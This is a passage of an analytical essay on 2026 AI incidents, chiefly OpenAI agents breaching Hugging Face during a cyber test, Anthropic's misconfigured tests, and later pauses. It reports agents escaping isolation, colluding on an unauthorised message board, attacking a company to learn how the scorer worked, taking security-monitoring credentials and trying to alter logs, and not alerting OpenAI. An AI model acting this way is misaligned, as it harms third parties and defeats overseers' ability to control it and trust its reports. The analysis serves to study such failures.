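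Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such, because they think risk lies in the interactions between components, people and organisations. A case involving OpenAI's models, from the month their article appeared, is difficult for this view.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found ways to reach one another and the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems.

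Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

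The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They do not seem to have been after the test answers, which they could already produce within hours of making contact. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include a check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

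OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four tendencies behind the breach: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often stated in their reasoning that attacking a real company was outside the task, and that most continued anyway. A few refused to take part, but none alerted OpenAI.

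OpenAI had helped to create these tendencies. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had trained the unreleased model that did most of the damage to be more persistent than many others and to collaborate more with other agents. During one training run, agents sometimes received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can reinforce that behavior. Such tendencies are properties of the model once training ends, but they result partly from the institution's decisions about how to train it.

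OpenAI's staff also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these observations were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

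Correcting only the models would probably have prevented the breach. An agent that stops and reports that a task is impossible has no reason to attack a third party, and the agents that refused show that this behaviour was possible. OpenAI is now training models to stop in such cases, though making the behaviour reliable across thousands of agents is harder than describing it.

Organisational changes alone would probably have prevented the breach too. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, which nobody did in June. OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers,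 that one agent in 100 would attempt a break-in without these protections. Among 30,000 agents, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attempts from 300 to three, so OpenAI would still need monitoring.

The Therac-25 radiation machine also combined a faulty component with a missing safeguard. But a software fault in such a machine does nothing to defeat an interlock, while OpenAI's agents acted against their controls. They obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring and tried to alter records of their actions. This difference supports the technical-limits claim, because a safeguard that contains today's model may not contain a more capable one. Researchers similarly said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents improve.

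The social scientist Hannes Cools objected to the idea that an AI system had gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He is right about the safeguards, but his claim that the system had followed specific instructions fits badly with the agents' statements that the attack was outside their task.

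Access to models can also matter for defence. According to the same article, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the intrusion, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. A law against publishing weights would therefore also hinder defenders, a harm that a list of possible misuses leaves out.

### Misconfigured tests and late notice

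Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which let models that had been told to hack reach real organisations. Correct configuration would probably have prevented these breaches whatever the models' tendencies, so the organisational failure is clearer than at OpenAI. A model that reliably checked whether a target was part of the exercise might also have stopped, but this is difficult to check when the test imitates the real world well. A more realistic test therefore depends more on the people who set its boundaries.

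Organisations can also fail after a breach by telling those affected too late. When OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about the access to a Medicare portal, the access had already happened. A better-behaved model would have prevented it, but prompt notice could only have limited any later harm, by letting officials examine records and warn people sooner.

### The shelved release and the voluntary pauses

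In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The September test identified a technical property, and the company acted on it. Neither would have been enough alone. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents exceed their limits in May, but the company kept running its tests. Without the September test, managers would have had less reason to give up a valuable product.

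We can't observe what the model would have done if customers had used it, so we don't know how large the benefit was. Shelving a public release also doesn't reduce risks inside the company. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

No law is known to have forced the decision, and an earlier change at Anthropic gives outsiders reason to doubt how far they can rely on such restraint. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

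Several voluntary pauses followed within months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models and safeguards worked. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the run started on 28 August.

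In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

These events suggest that a written pledge is a poor predictor of what a company will do, since Anthropic paused some of its work after removing its pledge. But the known pauses came after companies had discovered serious failures, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI said its August measures caused significant cost and delay, so they were more than symbolic. Anthropic weakened its pledge because of competition, which could also shorten the next pause at any company whose rivals keep training.

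Outside authorities played a smaller part in these decisions, although by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A threat of legal action may have made the pauses more likely, but the companies' own accounts can't show how much that threat mattered compared with concern about safety.

### What incident reports leave out

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI's reports contain many embarrassing details, which is some reason to trust them. They also include claims that nobody else has checked, such as the estimate that monitoring would have raised an alarm a day early. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Readers therefore can't judge how strongly those instructions encouraged persistence.

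The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was only partly independent, as they acknowledge. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company set the dates they could study. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that their wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

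A reader of the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

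The scope of an investigation also affects which causes investigators find. Wijk and colleagues studied how agents reasoned and cooperated, but not OpenAI's response or its planned remedies, so they could hardly conclude that management was the main problem. Security advisers who read OpenAI's report saw management failures, as the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) indicates. Both readings are compatible with the same facts. A count of reports that attribute incidents to models or to organisations would therefore mostly reflect who wrote the reports.

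Some failures never lead to an investigation. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures look plausible, build up over time and weaken the people who would have caught them. In the hospital that drafts letters with AI, for example, doctors might gradually stop checking doses because the letters are usually right, and no single day would stand out as the accident. The paper offers a framework but does not estimate how common such failures are. If they are common, the record of dramatic breaches distorts the picture of where harm comes from.

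Accidents that somebody prevented are missing too, which directly affects the comparison between layers. Suppose that models misbehave in 1,000 tests and that staff or monitors stop the misbehaviour in 990. The other ten become incidents, and each report describes both a misbehaving model and a failed safeguard. A reader of these reports would see safeguards fail every time, although they worked in 99 per cent of cases. The reports would also make the models look worse than they are, because they would omit every test in which a model behaved well with no safeguard running.

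Companies could correct for this by recording near misses, meaning failures that a safeguard stopped in time. Near misses can reveal dangerous faults. A software fault in the Chicago centre's Therac-20 had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired the machine, but Borger learned what the blown fuses meant only after two men in Texas had received fatal overdoses.
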